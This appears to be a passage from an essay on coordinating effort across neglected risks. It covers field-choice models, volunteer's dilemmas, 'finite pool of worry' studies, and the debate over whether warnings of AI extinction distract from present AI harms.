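Suppose two fields are equally important and tractable, with 100 people working in one and 10 in the other. If the good done each year in a field grows with the logarithm of the number of people working there, a person who moves to the smaller field does about ten times as much good there as in the larger one. After 45 people have moved, each field has 55 and nobody else should move. But if all 100 act on the same figures in the same week, the first field will have nobody and the second will have 110.

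New arrivals who all choose the same field do less harm than existing workers who all switch to it, because nobody leaves the other field. Suppose 200 students are choosing between a field of 10 people and a field of 100. Ideally, 145 would enter the smaller field and 55 the larger, leaving 155 people in each. If returns are logarithmic, sending all 200 to the smaller field achieves about 94% of the improvement that the ideal split would bring over sending them all to the larger one. A rush into a nearly empty field is therefore much better than everyone staying out of it.

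That result assumes the field can put all the newcomers to work. A young field may not have enough people to train them, and students who start training during a shortage of workers may all finish after it has ended. MATS found a shortage of supervisors in AI safety, so the field may already have a mild form of the first problem.

Shortages can reverse within a few years. In 2016, Todd's organisation surveyed 12 effective altruism organisations, and most said they were shorter of suitable people than of money. By 2024, senior people in AI safety said they were more worried about money, and in 2026 the largest funder was again short of staff. Changes in donors' wealth probably explain more of this than overreaction does.

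Novelty isn't always a good guide within a field either. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (2015), Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argue, contrary to an earlier model, that scientists who deliberately look for untried approaches don't necessarily search best.

Some actions can do harm even if only one person takes them. *Doing good together* describes what Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas call the unilateralist's curse. In their example, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. If ten scientists each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one will publish. The same could happen with a discovery that makes AI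 more powerful. 80,000 Hours advises people considering anything this risky to follow the median view of their colleagues, even if they disagree with it.

### What might help?

Published headcounts like McAleese's show whether a field is nearly empty, which is especially useful to someone who assumes that others have it covered. They don't show how crowded the field will be when a student finishes training, so counts of trainees and applicants would be useful too. 80,000 Hours also recommends surveys of which skills are common and which are in demand. It set up a job board in 2017, once there were too many vacancies to spread by word of mouth.

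Information of this kind is easy to provide and probably helps, but there is little evidence of how much. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that there is almost no formal study of coordination in communities whose members partly share a goal. People may also find it hard to act on what they learn. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* examines how hard it is in practice to move scientists from one method to another, and stresses well-planned training and recruitment instead. That fits the pivot penalty, since a student has less to lose by changing direction than a professor does.

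80,000 Hours suggests that people ask how the whole community should be divided among problems, instead of looking for the single best one. Each person can then enter an area that has too few people, preferably one that suits their comparative advantage. Its rough targets are 40% of people in the most effective area, 23% in the next one or two, 12% in research on priorities, 15% spread over neglected areas that might become important, and 10% in areas with a high chance of success.

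The figures are guesses, and 80,000 Hours thinks each could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more. It gives the example of Greg Lewis, a doctor who thought AI was probably the more important risk but decided to work on pandemics, partly because of his medical training. His choice shows that people can think this way, but not that a community with targets achieves more than one without them.

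**Choosing as if for everyone in a similar position.** Knowing how many people an area needs isn't enough to determine who should join it. Suppose an area needs 100 more people and 1,000 suitable people read about the shortage. If they all join, the area gets 900 too many, and if they all expect others to join, it gets nobody. Each of them can instead ask which rule would work best if all 1,000 followed it. For example, if each joined with a probability of one in ten, the area would usually get between 80 and 120 people.

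A better rule would be to join only if you are probably among the best-suited tenth, since the area would then get the right people as well as roughly the right number. But if people overrate themselves, too many will join. People also need a reasonable guess at how many others are in the same position, and most don't have one.

It can't replace talking to one another, either. When one volunteer is enough and everyone wants the same outcome, people who can't communicate do best if each acts with the probability given by Diekmann's formula, where *b* is now the benefit to the whole group. If that benefit is ten times the cost of acting, ten people who follow this rule still have an 8% chance that nobody acts, which a single conversation could reduce to nearly zero.

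When an employer chooses among applicants, people can offer to help without committing themselves to the work. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that people are more willing to volunteer when only one volunteer has to do the work, but the chance that nobody volunteers still rises with the size of the group. If the benefit is ten times the burden of doing the work, the chance that none of ten people volunteers is about 2%, compared with 8% when every volunteer has to do it.

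Donors can share the burden by agreeing on a rule. 80,000 Hours recommends that each of its own main donors offer a share of the money a project needs in proportion to their annual giving, up to half of the charity's budget. Donors can also agree on a minimum standard and fund anything they find above it, up to half the funding gap, without waiting to see what others do. Both rules give donors a reason to give early, but 80,000 Hours offers no figures on how much faster charities raise money under them.

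The best practical evidence that making someone responsible helps comes from asteroids. After Congress made NASA responsible for finding the largest ones, astronomers found nearly all of them. Better telescopes and computers were part of the reason, but NASA also had a duty to do the work, and others could check whether it had. A body given the job may still lack the means to do it, as NASA's missed target for smaller asteroids and its understaffed planetary defence office show.

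## Does attention to one risk take attention from the others?

A researcher who moves from asteroids to superintelligence does one year less work on asteroids for each year spent on superintelligence. People often assume that all attention works this way, and that each article, grant or parliamentary hearing about superintelligence leaves less for other dangers.

Hours spent working on one risk can't be spent on another, but money is more flexible. A foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between causes, but a new cause can also attract donors who would otherwise have kept their money. Some causes also have different funders. Congress pays for NASA's asteroid searches, so philanthropists could roughly triple their spending on AI safety this year without taking money from those searches.

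Public concern is harder to classify. People may have a limited amount of it, or worrying about one danger may make them more alert to others.

### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about the rest. Grist (2010) describes an early study of farmers in Argentina, who rated their worries about politics, the economy and the weather. Researchers then showed them a forecast of a rain shortage the following spring. As the farmers' concern about the climate rose, their concern about political instability fell, although the political situation hadn't changed.

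The Covid-19 pandemic was a much bigger test, because it gave nearly everyone a serious new worry within a few months. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Of four questions about how serious they thought climate change was, three showed no significant change in answers. Scores on the fourth, about the threat to respondents and their families, fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

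People talked about climate change less during the pandemic. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from about 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020.

Climate protests and the Australian wildfires also took place between the two surveys, and they might have raised concern about climate change while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain the result. Only 3% of respondents said they or a relative had joined the youth climate strikes, and having heard of such events was not significantly associated with a change in views. They suggested instead that climate change had become a permanent part of many people's pool of worry. If so, the result may not apply to a less familiar danger such as superintelligence, which has had less time to become a permanent worry.

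Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested worry and attention separately. Their 2020 poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, lists about 15,000 survey responses from six cities in the United States, Italy and China, along with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As Covid-19 cases rose, people said they thought less about climate change and terrorism, but they didn't worry less about either. Attention to the economy and unemployment rose, presumably because the pandemic was putting people out of work.

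The researchers also surveyed 5,059 Americans. The supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* shows that people who scored one point higher on worry about Covid-19 scored about half a point higher on worry about climate change, after allowing for politics, age and income. The same people were hardly more worried about immigration, which counts against the explanation that some people simply worry more about everything.

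Other studies have had mixed results. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, followed a panel of 7,998 Norwegians through the first year of the pandemic. The panel's concern about climate change fell slightly, according to a review by Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), *Beyond the finite pool of worry*. The review also cites a study that found that concern rose in several European countries, and an experiment in which mentioning Covid-19 or Russian aggression made Europeans less willing to support climate policies. So a new crisis may reduce support for action on an old danger even if people worry about that danger as much as before.

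Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own study used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly concerned about suffering bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years, compared with 44% of those the war had affected least. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and region. They had no survey from before the war, so the people the war hit hardest may already have been more worried. People who give the most extreme answer to one question may also tend to give extreme answers to others.

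The pandemic didn't cause the large fall in concern about climate change that we would expect if people had a strictly fixed amount of worry. The case for a finite pool of attention is stronger, as we would expect, because someone who is worried about two risks can still only read about one at a time.

### Do stories of AI catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

The same question divides people who worry about AI. Some think that warnings of extinction distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and faked pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were all American, except in the second experiment, which also included Britons.

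The researchers divided participants at random into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI catastrophe, one about AI's immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. Later versions of the experiment also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

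The catastrophe headlines added about a quarter of a point, on a five-point scale, to people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they even added 0.18 points to the belief that AI could cause such harms. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

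One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

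The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about biased software. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read one set of headlines and answered straight away. The main results also come from separate ratings, so participants could call both kinds of risk serious without choosing between them, whereas a voter with one vote or an editor with one front page has to choose. Hoes was cautious in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

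*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the result further, treating it as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, points out that the experiments concern individuals. They do not show whether talk of extinction changes what institutions fund, which experts they consult and what they regulate.

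The later paper *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that there may not be much public concern to divide. It reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. It also reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

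Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaigning organisations and want stricter rules for AI. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms to build support for rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their plan assumes that concern about everyday harms can help efforts to prevent catastrophe, but they tested which messages appealed to people, not whether a message about jobs made anyone more or less worried about extinction.

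### The dispute over funding and regulators

Researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study present harms, often worry less about losing the public's attention than about losing that of funders, students and officials. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes their complaint that people concerned with existential risk have been better organised, have recruited more students and have placed sympathisers in influential posts. As a result, these researchers say, governments frame AI policy around speculative dangers, while people who documented real harms struggle to get funding. Some add that talk of all-powerful machines benefits AI companies by making their products sound impressive.

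Bristow and colleagues note that people on the other side sometimes dispute that this imbalance exists. They also warn that the division into two camps is partly a caricature, since many people belong to neither and the camps support many of the same policies.

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the risk. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is practically impossible will see any money spent on preventing it as wasted, even if that money would never have gone to AI ethics. But a person who puts the chance at one in ten could accept that this spending takes money from work on present harms and still think it worthwhile.

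Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to assess as a formal argument the complaint that talking about existential risk distracts people from present harms. The distraction is supposed to come from four effects of such talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering the debate towards the future, and politicians writing laws about future AI.

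One analysis found little support for the claims that talk of extinction brings AI companies money and political influence, or that it takes attention from AI's current harms. ChatGPT's success explains the surge of investment more simply than talk of extinction does. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down. Current harms have also continued to receive attention and money. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding.

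Swoboda and colleagues did acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, a person worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while a person worried about superintelligence may think this does nothing to prevent a takeover. Risto Uuk, a co-author, is not a neutral judge because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

A bigger weakness is that we can't tell from the evidence what would have happened without the talk of extinction. If funding for AI ethics rose from $10 million to $12 million, for example, it might otherwise have risen to $15 million. Most of the evidence is also from 2023 and 2024, before the largest increases in AI safety funding. The evidence makes severe distraction unlikely in those years, but it can't rule out a moderate amount.

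A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) asked why people shouldn't care about both. He argued that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price accepted that time and money are finite, and thought this was a reason for people working on the two kinds of risk to plan together. His principle is a reason for someone to look into a possible catastrophe, but it doesn't determine how many people should, which is the harder question for a funder or a government.

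### When do worries compete?

The economist Daron Acemoglu argued that people should worry about what AI was already doing, especially to jobs, instead of about superintelligence. In the 2021 Astral Codex Ten post *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Scott Alexander tested this reasoning on other subjects. He pointed out that hardly anyone says people should worry about the police faking evidence instead of about police brutality, or about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of about nuclear war.

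He borrowed the distinction between complements and substitutes from economics. Having more of a good makes people want more of its complements and less of its substitutes. Complaints about police violence and about faked evidence are probably complements, because both lead people to distrust the police. Most pairs of unrelated worries barely affect each other. He wrote, deliberately exaggerating, that it would be odd if present and future AI risks were the only two substitutes in the intellectual universe.

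Alexander thought it more plausible that causes compete for money, but only when they have the same funders. He expected that if the Long-Term Future Fund stopped paying for research on superintelligence, it would fund work on preventing nuclear war, pandemics or other existential risks rather than research on algorithmic bias.

This reply answers Acemoglu, but it also means that existential risks compete with one another. A donor who wants to prevent extinction, or who compares causes by how much good another dollar would do, might take money from asteroid research to pay for AI safety.

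Astral Codex Ten's readers gave other examples of real competition. Several said they had often heard arguments like the ones Alexander found strange, such as the articles in early 2020 that told people to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus. One pointed to Congress, where time spent debating one bill leaves less for others. Students talking late at night, by contrast, can worry about as many things as they like. Another reader thought credibility was the scarce resource, because campaigners may get only two or three chances in a generation to convince the public that something from science fiction is a real danger.

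The example of Congress shows how both sides of the AI dispute could be partly right. Voters can worry about extinction without worrying less about bias, but the officials who have to act on those worries have limited time. A committee that holds ten hearings on AI in a year has to divide them between the two subjects, though some hearings may serve both, since a law requiring companies to test their models could cover bias as well as dangerous abilities. To find out how much distraction there is, researchers would need to track regulators' agendas and funders' decisions, which surveys of newspaper readers don't measure.

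Students also have limited hours, but how much AI ethics loses when they choose AI safety depends on what they would have done otherwise. AI ethics loses a researcher if a student who joins an AI safety group would otherwise have audited hiring software, but not if the student would have worked in advertising.

### Worry and working hours

Aaronson's 2008 argument was about working hours, which are limited whether or not people's capacity for worry is. Evidence on whether the public can worry about climate change and a pandemic at the same time therefore doesn't show whether he should have changed fields.

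The evidence is more relevant to Hanson's hope that Aaronson would help make the subject respectable, which Aaronson could have done with occasional blog posts. Judging by the later experiments, such posts probably wouldn't have made his readers care less about other dangers, though the posts would have taken up some of their reading time.

Public worry about a risk does not ensure that enough people work on it. NASA's planetary defence office is short of staff even though most Americans want the agency to watch for dangerous asteroids.
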